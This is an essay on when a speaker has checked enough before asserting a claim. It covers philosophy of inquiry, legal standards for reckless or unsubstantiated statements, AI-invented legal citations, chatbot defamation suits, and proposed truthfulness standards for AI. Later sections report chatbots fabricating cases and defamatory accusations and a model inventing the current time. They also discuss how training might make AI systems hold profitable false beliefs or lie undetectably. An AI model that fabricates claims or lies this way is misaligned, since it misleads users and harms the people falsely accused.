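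Philosophers disagree about what entitles us to take somebody's word. Some hold that we may believe what people tell us unless there is reason for doubt, such as evidence that the speaker is unreliable. Others require positive reasons for trusting the speaker. The first view easily explains why a visitor can believe a stranger's directions to her hotel, and the second why she should not believe an anonymous blogger. On both views, a programmer may repeat what a reliable colleague has told him about a patch, unless he has unanswered reasons to doubt her. The views differ mainly on sources he knows nothing about, and in those cases he can avoid the problem by saying where he got the information. Doing so also prevents false confirmation. If three people repeat one person's guess without saying where it came from, a fourth may think that all three checked it.

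Memory can also replace a fresh check, because it preserves the result of an earlier one. In *Why Double-Check?* (Woodard 2022), Sam remembers on Thursday that he put a bottle of sauce in his backpack on Monday. The memory has faded a little, but Woodard thinks Sam still knows the bottle is there.

But memories and records go out of date. Flores and Woodard, in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, describe a man, Gabe, who says that there are 10 per cent fewer jobs in finance this year than last. He read this in an old magazine at his therapist's office and assumed the magazine was current, although he should know that waiting rooms are full of old ones. Similarly, a programmer who saw the tests pass yesterday and has edited the code five times since can say from memory that they passed yesterday, but not that they pass now.

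A speaker doesn't need to check common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. So many people have had reason to check it that someone would have found an error long ago, and nobody who hears it assumes the speaker has just looked it up.

### When to stop

Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, imagines someone who turns off the stove and then keeps checking that it is off. She looks at the dial twice, feels the burner, sends a neighbour to look, and then sends a friend in case the neighbour is untrustworthy. Each check may improve her evidence, so it is hard to say what she is doing wrong beyond wasting time.

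Friedman's explanation is that people who genuinely check again have to reopen the question, which means suspending judgement about the answer. This is often reasonable even when they know the answer. For example, we are glad when a doctor who knows which arm to amputate checks again. But evidence can become too good for suspending judgement to make sense. If I have just been chatting to Joe on the sofa, I can't sensibly claim to have no view on whether he is at the party. Past that point there is something wrong with checking again, even if it would produce more evidence. Friedman does not say exactly where that point is, and she allows that it may vary with what is at stake.

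Woodard denies that checking again requires giving up what one knows, even for a moment. A student who solves an equation, gets 15, and checks it by putting 15 back into the equation can know the answer the whole time. She may want to be more certain, or to guard against a kind of mistake that her first method would have missed. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, also defends double-checking what one knows, arguing that an inquirer may have reason to set some of her knowledge aside.

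This dispute matters less for judging speakers than it might seem, because neither Friedman nor Woodard thinks that people must generally recheck what they know before they say it. Woodard does consider Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who knows that she has to remove the left kidney and looks at the chart again before operating. Woodard sees some reason to call the second look a requirement but does not endorse that view.

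A more practical reason to stop is that each further set of tests catches fewer bad patches but might take just as long to run. The programmer's first set catches 45 of the 50 bad patches in every 1,000. A second set, equally good and independent of the first, would catch 4 or 5 more, and a third would catch about one more in every 2,000 patches. Running the first set again will usually catch nothing more, because the ratios multiply only when the checks could fail for different reasons.

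Time spent on one check is also unavailable for others. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, describes someone who stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To count correctly, she has to ignore nearly everything else she could be learning. Friedman proposes that someone who wants to find out the answer to a question ought to do what is necessary to find it out. This rule explains why a person who wants the number of windows should not guess, but it gives no reason to test a patch to a programmer who already feels sure it works and has no wish to find out. Any duty he has to test it must come from what he tells his colleague and what she will do as a result.

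### What raises the duty

Philosophers disagree about whether people who fail to look for evidence are making a mistake about what to believe or only a practical or moral mistake. Flores and Woodard argue that it is a mistake about what to believe, because we trust such people less afterwards. One of their examples is Claire, who gets all her nutrition news from a website that promotes fads. She passes on its advice to put coconut oil in coffee, which in the story happens to have scientific support. Flores and Woodard expect us to trust her less about nutrition anyway once we learn where she got the advice. They rely on their own reactions to such stories, not on a survey, but most of the people Kneer asked about the man with a hunch about a departure gate reacted similarly. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, thinks the norms of inquiry are practical. A listener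 doesn't need to settle this disagreement, since she has reason to be warier of Claire on either view.

How much checking a claim calls for depends partly on how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble it would be to check. *Why Double-Check?* describes a commuter who thinks that the train at platform A goes to Manhattan. Taking the wrong train would be only a minor inconvenience, but looking at the sign would be an even smaller one, so he prefers to look.

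The programmer's tests prevent a false "it works" for 4.5 per cent of patches. If a false report wastes two hours of her colleague's time, testing saves an average of 5.4 minutes per patch, so a two-minute test is worth running. If a false report wastes ten minutes, the average saving is 27 seconds, and running it on every patch is a poor use of her time.

Signs of trouble make a claim more likely to be false, so the speaker has more reason to check it. Correcting the spelling of an error message looked harmless, but it would have needed a test if someone had mentioned that another program searches for that message.

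The commuter both spends the time on the check and suffers from any mistake. A speaker who skips a check saves himself the two minutes, but somebody else may lose the two hours, so his own convenience is a bad guide to how much he should check. He owes more checking to a colleague who is about to release the code to customers than to one who is idly curious, and less to one who will run the tests herself whatever he tells her. But a flat "it works" may persuade her to skip the tests, and then neither of them has checked the code.

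Wording can create a duty to check even when little is at stake. Someone who says "I have confirmed it" should have done the checking those words describe. If the matter is too trivial to justify that work, the speaker can leave out the words.

### What a hedge changes

Flores and Woodard note that we may withhold criticism from people who say they were short of time and relied on a quick search. A speaker who says of a patch, "I haven't tested this," has made a true statement about his own work, and the listener can decide whether to test the patch, ask him to test it, or take the risk. Honesty no longer requires the speaker to test it.

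"I think it works" is less helpful, because she can tell that he might be wrong but not whether he ran a weak test, no test, or a good test and is naturally modest. "It will probably work" is better supported when 95 per cent of his patches work, though she may still want to know that he is relying on his past record.

Like a test that always passes, a hedge is uninformative when a speaker attaches it to every claim. If a speaker says "I think" before tested and untested claims alike, the listener can't tell from the phrase which claims were tested.

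A hedge may also leave a speaker's other duties in place. A surgeon who says "I think it's the left kidney, but I haven't looked at the chart" is being honest, but she still has a duty to check the chart.

### Catching a speaker who never checks

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a programmer tests her patches, but can see only whether the patches she said worked really did. If a fraction f of her reports are false, independently of one another, the chance that n reports in a row are all true is (1 − f)ⁿ.

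For a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one falsehood, the auditor needs that figure to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms of (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

and the auditor rounds up. The results for the two programmers are as follows.

| Share of patches that work | Speaker | False reports | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Never tests | 5% | 59 |
| 95% | Always tests | about 0.5% | 571 |
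| 99% | Never tests | 1% | 299 |
| 99% | Always tests | about 0.1% | 2,968 |

The better the programmer is at writing patches, the longer her failure to test them stays hidden. If she never runs the tests, an auditor who can see whether she ran them needs only one report to discover the failure, because all her reports are unchecked.

Most careless people are less consistent than that. If a programmer skips the tests for one in ten of the patches she vouches for, an auditor who can see the test runs needs 29 reports to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a skipped test. An auditor who can see only whether the patches worked needs 307 to find a falsehood, assuming as before that 95 per cent of patches work.

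Finding a falsehood would not prove much anyway. Over 59 reports, the programmer who never tests has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one false report, and the one who always tests has a 27 per cent chance. The ratio is about 3.6, so finding a falsehood is a considerably weaker check on whether someone tests than the tests are on the code. If the auditor reads all 59 reports and finds exactly one falsehood, that is slight evidence that the programmer does test. The programmer who always tests makes exactly one false report about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the one who never tests, who would usually make more.

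In one respect, these figures overstate how well an auditor who sees the test runs would do, because they are based on the assumption that the tests are good. A record that a programmer ran a test is no use until the auditor knows whether the test could have failed.

### Setting the standard

To call a statement "unchecked" is to say that the speaker did less checking than the claim called for, so someone has to decide how much it called for. Whether a statement is false, or whether its speaker disbelieves it, doesn't depend on such a standard. Suppose that a programmer runs a quick test that passes every good patch but catches only half of the bad ones. Her "it works" is wrong about 2.6 per cent of the time, roughly midway between the rates for a programmer who never tests and one who runs the full set of tests. That error rate doesn't determine whether she has checked. Her colleague might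 say that she has if the patch changes the colour of a button, but not if it controls a pacemaker.

Speakers can't set their own standard for checking, because those with the lowest standards would then never count as making an unchecked assertion. Woodard raises a similar worry about letting what people ought to check depend on their own aims. A listener who sets the standard after learning that the code failed will be tempted to demand whichever test would have caught the fault. That leaves an outside standard, such as professional custom, a court's view of what a reasonable person would do or, for an AI system, the checking that comparable systems manage to do. These standards can disagree, and a whole profession can be careless.

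Sometimes a speaker's own words specify the check, so no outside standard is needed to judge whether he did enough. If he says "I ran the full set of tests on this version," his claim is true only if he ran them. But when he says only "It works," two people who agree about everything he did may still disagree about whether he checked enough.

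## How courts and regulators judge statements made without checking

Courts have to decide how much checking a claim required, because the outcome of the case depends on it. Some legal rules make a speaker liable only if he disbelieved or seriously doubted what he said, while others make him liable for failing to look into it, whatever he believed. A few apply to speakers who knew they didn't know whether their claims were true.

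### Fraud and honest belief

The leading English case on fraud concerned a tramway company in Plymouth and Devonport. An Act of Parliament allowed the company to run its carriages by animal power and, if the Board of Trade consented, by steam. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam, but did not mention that it needed consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board of Trade then refused consent for most of the line, the company went into liquidation, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

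The Court of Appeal found for Peek because the directors had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Lord Herschell held that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He treated recklessness as one form of lacking belief, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. The directors had honestly thought their statement was fair, so they were not liable, however poor their reasons.

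By this standard, the wrong guesser who reported that the tests had passed did not commit fraud, because she felt sure that her code worked. The result would be different for someone who had no idea whether it worked. Herschell approved an earlier judge's view that people who make a statement for others to act on vouch for their own belief in it. If they lack that belief, they have misrepresented what they believe, even if they do not know the statement is false.

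A missing check can still be evidence of fraud. Herschell thought the grounds for an alleged belief were a very important test of whether the speaker really held it. He would have treated a speaker who "purposely abstained from inquiring" as no better than a liar. Clifford's shipowner, who talked himself out of his doubts, comes close to being such a speaker.

Herschell reached this result with some reluctance. He saw a good case for making people who issue a prospectus liable for carelessness, but thought only Parliament could make that change. Parliament soon passed the Directors Liability Act 1890, which LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek* describes as a response to the decision. The Act made directors liable for an untrue statement in a prospectus unless they proved they had believed it on reasonable grounds.

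In other areas, people harmed by careless statements often had no remedy. In 1953 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by a woman who had read a false newspaper report that her husband and children were dead. One of the judges, Justice Locke, held that she had no case because the newspaper had believed the report and published it without malice, even though it had failed to make adequate inquiries. Ten years later, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it. The bank was not liable because it had given its opinion "without responsibility".

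A statement that happens to be true is never deceit, even if the speaker made it up. If the directors had invented their statement that the company had the right to use steam, and it had turned out to be true, Peek would have had no claim.

### Defamation of public figures

In the United States, public officials who sue over a false statement about their official conduct have had to prove "actual malice" since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). This means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the speaker acted out of spite. The newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that contained several errors, without checking it against its own files, which would have exposed some of them. The Supreme Court considered this negligence at most and overturned a $500,000 award to a city commissioner in Montgomery,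 Alabama. It later extended the rule to other public figures.

*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) explained what recklessness meant. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read on television a union member's accusations against a deputy sheriff without checking them. The Court held that the deputy had to show that St. Amant in fact had serious doubts about the accusations, not just that a careful person would have investigated first. It recognised that this test could reward people for not inquiring, but thought a stricter one would deter people from saying true things. It added that a speaker's claim to have believed a story is unlikely to succeed as a defence if he invented it, got it from an unverified anonymous telephone call, or repeated something wildly improbable.

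The Court found enough evidence of recklessness in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989). An Ohio newspaper had reported a woman's accusation that Daniel Connaughton, a candidate for judge, had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip in return for help against his opponent. Nobody at the newspaper interviewed the sister, the most important witness, or listened to a recording Connaughton had supplied. The Court repeated that failing to investigate is not enough by itself, but held that the jury could infer from these omissions that the newspaper had deliberately avoided the truth.

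Private individuals suing for defamation usually have less to prove than public figures. In Tennessee, for example, they can prove fault by showing that the speaker was negligent in failing to find out whether the statement was true. But only a false statement is defamatory, so a speaker who didn't check but happened to be right is not liable, whoever the plaintiff is.

### Speakers who know that they do not know

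The False Claims Act lets the United States government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and "reckless disregard" of whether the claim is true, and the government does not have to prove intent to defraud.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistle-blowers alleged that pharmacies had overcharged public health programmes. The pharmacies were supposed to report their "usual and customary" prices, but allegedly reported list prices while selling to most customers at a discount. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that their reports were accurate on one reasonable reading. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a reasonable reading did not protect them if they had not believed it when they submitted their claims. A company is reckless if it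 is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submits it anyway. The Court left open whether a company that fails to notice an obvious risk could also be reckless.

Requiring proof of what the speaker actually thought protected a careless newspaper in *Sullivan*, but the same requirement worked against the defendants in *SuperValu*, because they couldn't rely on a justification their lawyers had thought of afterwards. Similarly, a programmer's support for "the tests pass" is the evidence he had when he said it, and a successful test run the next day doesn't add to that support.

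The Act applies only to false claims, so a company that guesses its prices and happens to be right does not break it.

Section 125 of the California Penal Code, which concerns perjury, comes close to prohibiting unchecked assertion. It treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a knowingly false one. A witness can avoid this by adding "I think" or "as far as I remember".

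The law is less clear about a witness who swears to a guess that turns out to be true. Section 125 does not specify whether the statement must be false. William Hawkins, in his eighteenth-century treatise on English criminal law, thought that a witness who swore to something he did not know was just as guilty if it proved true, and Clifford takes the same view of the accusers in his example. But California defines perjury as stating something one knows to be false, and under its standard jury instructions, a defendant who actually believed what he said is not guilty. A witness who felt sure of his guess would therefore probably be acquitted, even if the guess had been wrong.

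### Rules that require an inquiry

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its claims have adequate support, to the best of his knowledge and belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who made no such inquiry violates the rule even if he sincerely believed the claims.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether this rule allows sanctions when a complaint filed without investigation turns out to be well founded. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), lawyers had copied another firm's complaint without investigating the facts themselves. The Third Circuit upheld sanctions without deciding whether the complaint had merit, and approved a remark that a shot in the dark deserves a sanction even if it hits the mark. Two years later, in *In re Keegan Management*, the Ninth Circuit held that a judge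 may not sanction a lawyer for a well-founded complaint solely because she failed to investigate it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. It adopted this rule in *Pfizer* (1972), a case about advertisements claiming that the sunburn treatment Un-Burn anaesthetised nerves in the skin. The Commission dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but has applied the rule ever since. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, and how easily the advertiser could get the evidence. Similar considerations determine how carefully a programmer should test a patch. An advertiser that mentions a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", must have at least that support.

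In 2024 the FTC used the rule against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. A claim that turns out to be true still breaks the rule if the advertiser had no evidence for it beforehand, but the Commission may consider later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing.

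In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it is wrong, but that it can mislead investors if it leaves out facts about how the company reached it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, when investors would expect it to have made some legal inquiry. Under the law on share offerings, investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

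The decision treats some opinions as claims about the work the speaker did to form them. Investors must still identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, and a court must consider any hedges. If the company never asked a lawyer and its contracts proved lawful, investors who believed it had asked one would still have been wrong, but they would rarely have lost money as a result.

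| Rule | What must be proved about the speaker | Does a lucky truth escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | No honest belief | Yes |
| Defamation of a public figure | Knowledge of falsity or serious doubts | Yes |
| False Claims Act | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or awareness of a substantial risk | Yes |
| California Penal Code, section 125 | Did not know the statement was true | Probably, if he believed it |
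| Rule 11 | No reasonable inquiry | Courts disagree |
| FTC substantiation | No reasonable basis beforehand | No, but the FTC may not sue |
| *Omnicare* | Omitted facts that made the opinion misleading | In practice, usually |

### Documents, belief and free speech

The FTC can ask an advertiser for the evidence it had when an advertisement appeared. If the advertiser had none, the FTC doesn't need to find out whether it believed the claim. If the advertiser had some, experts may disagree about whether the evidence was good enough, but they can assess it by reading the studies.

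In *Derry v Peek*, the judges had to decide what five directors had believed several years earlier. Lord Herschell relied heavily on the trial judge, who had watched the directors give evidence and thought them truthful. Lord Halsbury was less satisfied. Although the legal test was what the directors believed, he wanted to know how the prospectus had come to give steam such prominence. He would have liked evidence from the person who drafted it and an account of the discussions about changing it.

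Courts accept this difficulty partly because a mistaken finding of fraud can ruin an honest person. Lord Bramwell was glad to clear "five men of good character and conduct". In defamation, the main concern is that people may keep quiet about things that are true because they fear having to prove in court that they checked enough. Lord Diplock gave a related reason in *Horrocks v Lowe* (1974), a case about a councillor's speech at a council meeting. In a passage that Alexi's *The Law of Qualified Privilege* quotes, he distinguished indifference to the truth from "carelessness, impulsiveness or irrationality" in forming a sincere belief, because the law protects what people say on such occasions and many of them reason badly.

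These arguments are weaker for advertisers, who know their own products and profit from their claims about them, and for lawyers, who are trained to look up cases.

### Invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered yes, but this was hardly a check because he was consulting the same source again. The lawyers stood by the citations even after the other side and the court could not find the cases. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them $5,000.

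Damien Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database held 712 decisions by December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. These counts leave out lawyers who cited sources without reading them if the sources all turned out to be real.

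An invented citation is unusual because its falsity is also good evidence that nobody checked it. A lawyer who looks for a nonexistent case in the law reports will almost always find that it isn't there.

In the *LiveVideo* litigation in New York, a brief still contained a sentence in which an AI tool introduced its "revised and more coherent version of the text". National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* explains that the magistrate judge treated signs of AI drafting as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duties under Rule 11, not as a separate offence.

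Proof that a lawyer failed to check a filing is not always enough for sanctions under Rule 11. When the other side asks for sanctions, the lawyer normally has 21 days to withdraw the document. A judge who acts on her own initiative does not have to give the lawyer that chance, so federal courts in New York require her to find bad faith before imposing sanctions.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied this standard in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). One of the defence lawyer's briefs cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one after the judge had warned him. In February 2026 she found that he had known the cases were unsound or had consciously avoided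 finding out, and she entered judgment against his client. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She noted that even if she had believed his whole explanation, he would have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them.

So she could establish the breach from the brief and the lawyer's own account of his work. To find bad faith, she also had to consider his state of mind, and his conduct after the court challenged his citations was strong evidence of it.

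A lawyer who checks can also be misled. In *Gharavi v. Google* (January 2026), a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case that had come from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. Charlotin records that the judge refused sanctions because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith. A well-known source does not always protect a lawyer from sanctions, though. In April 2026, two federal courts imposed sanctions of $2,500 each over invented cases for which Charlotin lists LexisNexis products as the tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which AI legal research tools gave invented or false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

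Judges sometimes find that someone broke a rule but don't penalize them, much as philosophers say that a speaker broke a rule but has an excuse. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules over one brief. The judge fined only two of them, because the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

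UNC Law Library also describes a 2026 state court rule that requires filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist and the citations are accurate. A lawyer who signs this statement without checking the citations has made a false claim about his own work, even if every case is real.

### Defamation by chatbots

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. The suit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

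The court gave three reasons. It held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as stating "actual facts", according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document, he had the real complaint, and he worked out within about ninety minutes that the answer was false. The court also found that Walters had suffered no recoverable damage. Finally, it held that he had not shown even negligence, and so could not show actual malice, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

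Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the court relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers. Such efforts may make ChatGPT right more often, but they don't check what it said about Walters. ChatGPT said it couldn't read a complaint and then summarised it, which would ordinarily be a clear case of unchecked assertion. OpenAI's best defence is the warning, since the journalist could learn from it that the check was missing. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* points out that the court seems to treat any steps against false answers as ruling out actual malice.

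OpenAI's general disclaimers are a weaker defence than the specific warning about the document, because a disclaimer that covers every claim doesn't help the user see which claims to doubt. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying that it may not be true.

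OpenAI had no reason to know about the statement before Walters complained. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he warned Google repeatedly. According to his complaint, he first reported false statements by its chatbot in December 2023, and his letters reached Google's legal department in July and August 2025. He lists 22 later outputs, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), decided in July, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case and rejected Google's argument that Starbuck had not adequately alleged actual malice. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes the allegations are true and considers only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google was at fault.

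Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's own statements. He alleges that it admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a deliberate political bias. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, argues that such statements are not evidence of the facts they describe. It gives more weight to the allegation that the company had been notified, because publishing the same falsehoods after executives and lawyers knew about them might amount to actual malice. Letters to the company and its response are also much better evidence than a chatbot's account of its own motives.

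In a similar case in Illinois, James Keene, an author and television producer, says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he had murdered three women and was serving a life sentence. He had in fact served 17 months for a marijuana offence. He says he warned Google several times. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge accepted two of Google's grounds for dismissal, rejected two others, and allowed Keene to file an amended complaint.

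A German court has ordered Google to remove AI Overviews that confused two publishers with other companies and falsely linked them to dubious business practices, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. ASIS International (2026) reports that Google did not correct the statements after the publishers sent a formal demand. German courts can order a party to stop repeating a false statement without proof of fault, so the court did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

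## Defining the fault for AI systems without assuming beliefs or intentions

A chatbot can't be sued, so Walters sued OpenAI, and Starbuck and Keene sued Google. The courts therefore had little reason to ask whether the chatbot itself had said anything in the sense that a person does. A critic who accuses a chatbot of unchecked assertion has to answer that question or define the fault so that the answer doesn't matter.

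### Whether a language model asserts anything

Whether an AI system can make assertions depends on what makes a statement an assertion. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts the main theories into four groups, which define assertions by the norms that govern them, their effects, their causes, or the commitments that come with them. A language model's output clearly has effects, since people believe it and act on it. The case for calling that output assertion is much weaker if an assertion has to come from a belief that the speaker intends to express.

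In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert. A system must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. Butlin and Viebahn argue that a model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable a model to meet it, but they think the model still fails the second. Users can complain about a chatbot or stop trusting it, so someone who thinks chatbots assert will want to know why these responses aren't sanctions.

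*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also argues that current models cannot assert, but it describes a possible reply. An enthusiast could grant that assertion requires intentions, that models have none, and that their output is only "quasi-assertion". People might still gain knowledge from that output as they do from human statements, if all a listener needs is a reliable causal link between the sentence and some earlier state of information. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, for example, though it has no intentions either.

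Others take a middle position. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) look at how the ability to assert develops and conclude that chatbots are "proto-assertors". Marsili holds that a chatbot's output satisfies different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people are inclined both to say that chatbots make assertions and to deny it.

Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer can leave open whether the system has beliefs or intentions. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) proposes judging outputs by how people use them. If users take an output as a claim to know something, we can ask whether the system had grounds for that claim without attributing any mental states to it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the current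 time, the model agreed and apologised. The model had no information about the current time, so its answer could have been right only by luck, whether or not the model believed it.

Another example is less convincing. A model tells a customer that, "based on typical shipping times", a parcel should arrive within three to five business days. DeVilling calls this fabricated because the model had no shipping data, but the sentence gives its basis and doesn't imply that anyone has looked up the parcel.

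### Who answers for the output

Blame, unlike reliance, requires someone to hold responsible. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most philosophers who have written about this hold the chatbot's owners responsible and treat the chatbot as their proxy. This view works best when a person has adopted the output. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed ChatGPT's fabrications under their own names, so the assertions were theirs. It is less plausible that OpenAI asserted that Mark Walters was an embezzler when ChatGPT generated that claim, since presumably nobody at the company had seen it.

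Williams and Bayne reject both the proxy view and the suggestion that talking to a chatbot is a kind of fiction. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can't make sense of their conversations with a chatbot unless they attribute the statements to it. If so, we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or conclude that chatbots don't really speak, and the paper favors the first option.

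Evans and colleagues divide responsibility for a falsehood according to what went wrong, regardless of whether the system asserted anything. Developers are responsible if they built a system that doesn't aim robustly at truth, and users or companies are responsible if their instructions caused the falsehood. If an outside source misled the system, there was probably no negligence and nobody should pay. But this excuse doesn't cover developers who feed misleading information to their own system.

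### Honest systems and truthful systems

*Truthful AI* connects honesty (stating only what one believes) with truthfulness (stating only what is true) through a third property. A system is "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. (So is a system that never says anything, which is why developers have to aim for useful answers as well.)

Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce honesty by itself. A developer who wanted a system to lie with impunity could make its workings impossible to interpret, and training might push a system in that direction without anyone intending it. Regulators could certify only designs whose honesty is easy to inspect, but that might be expensive and discourage developers from taking part.

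Honesty is also hard to define in a system with many parts. Suppose a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. The company has arguably lied, though she hasn't. A large AI system might similarly mislead people even if no identifiable part of it states something that part disbelieves.

A rule against stating what one disbelieves also has a loophole, because a speaker can comply by coming to believe the falsehood. Training that rewards both honesty and a profitable false claim may therefore produce a system that believes the claim. Clifford's shipowner similarly talked himself into a profitable false belief. Evans and colleagues add that a developer might switch such beliefs on only when they were useful.

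Their definition of a lie differs from the one used so far because it does not depend on belief. An AI system's false statement is a "lie" if some process has strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. We can test for this by asking what the system would have said if the facts had been different. If it would have said what was profitable rather than what was true, it was lying. This is close to Melchior's test for a worthless check.

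### Negligent falsehoods

No one always knows which statements are false, so a standard against all falsehoods would be unworkable. Evans and colleagues instead propose a standard against negligent falsehoods, which they identify with a two-part test.

Evaluators first decide whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, using everything known by the time they judge it. The acceptable likelihood depends on the subject and on how confident the statement sounded. A claim that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true can still fail if the system stated it as certain. Hedging makes a statement much more likely to pass, so a system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

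The evaluators then decide whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem at the time. They may count only information that the system had, could easily have got, or should have received from its developer or owner. They should ignore how capable this particular system was and consider what other systems could have managed, much as courts compare a defendant with a reasonable person. Otherwise, companies could escape blame by releasing weak systems.

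One way to make the comparison is to put other systems in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI system that sells hats and tells customers the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim was negligent if almost all other sales systems would have said something significantly more truthful, such as "I don't know". But other sales systems are also built to sell hats. If they would all exaggerate, none of them would count as negligent, just as professional custom can excuse a careless profession.

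One way to define the fault without assuming beliefs or intentions is to have evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and to train a group of benchmark systems to predict those scores. A statement is a negligent falsehood if the evaluators' score and the benchmark systems' predictions are both below some threshold.

Neither method depends on why the system made the statement. A system that misdescribed the hats through a random error would get the same verdict as one that did so because the lie sold hats. Evaluators therefore don't have to prove a motive, but they lose information that people usually want. Evans and colleagues allow that later standards might take into account whether a falsehood was motivated.

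### Where luck comes back in

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and four of the speakers from the software example are AI agents that have each reported that some code works. The scores below are invented, but they follow the rules about which information counts.

| Agent | Evaluators' score | Benchmark systems' score | Negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled tester | 0.01 | 0.97 | No |
| Wrong guesser | 0.01 | 0.05 | Yes |
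| Liar | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Lucky guesser | 0.99 | 0.97 | No |

The misled tester is not at fault because all the information available at the time supported her claim. The wrong guesser gets such a low score from the benchmark systems because she could easily have run the tests, which would have failed. Counting information that a system could easily have got in effect gives it a duty to check.

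The same rule helps the lucky guesser. He didn't run his tests, but they would have passed, so the benchmark systems treat him as if he had seen them pass. Under this rule, only the wrong guesser is at fault, even though she did exactly what he did.

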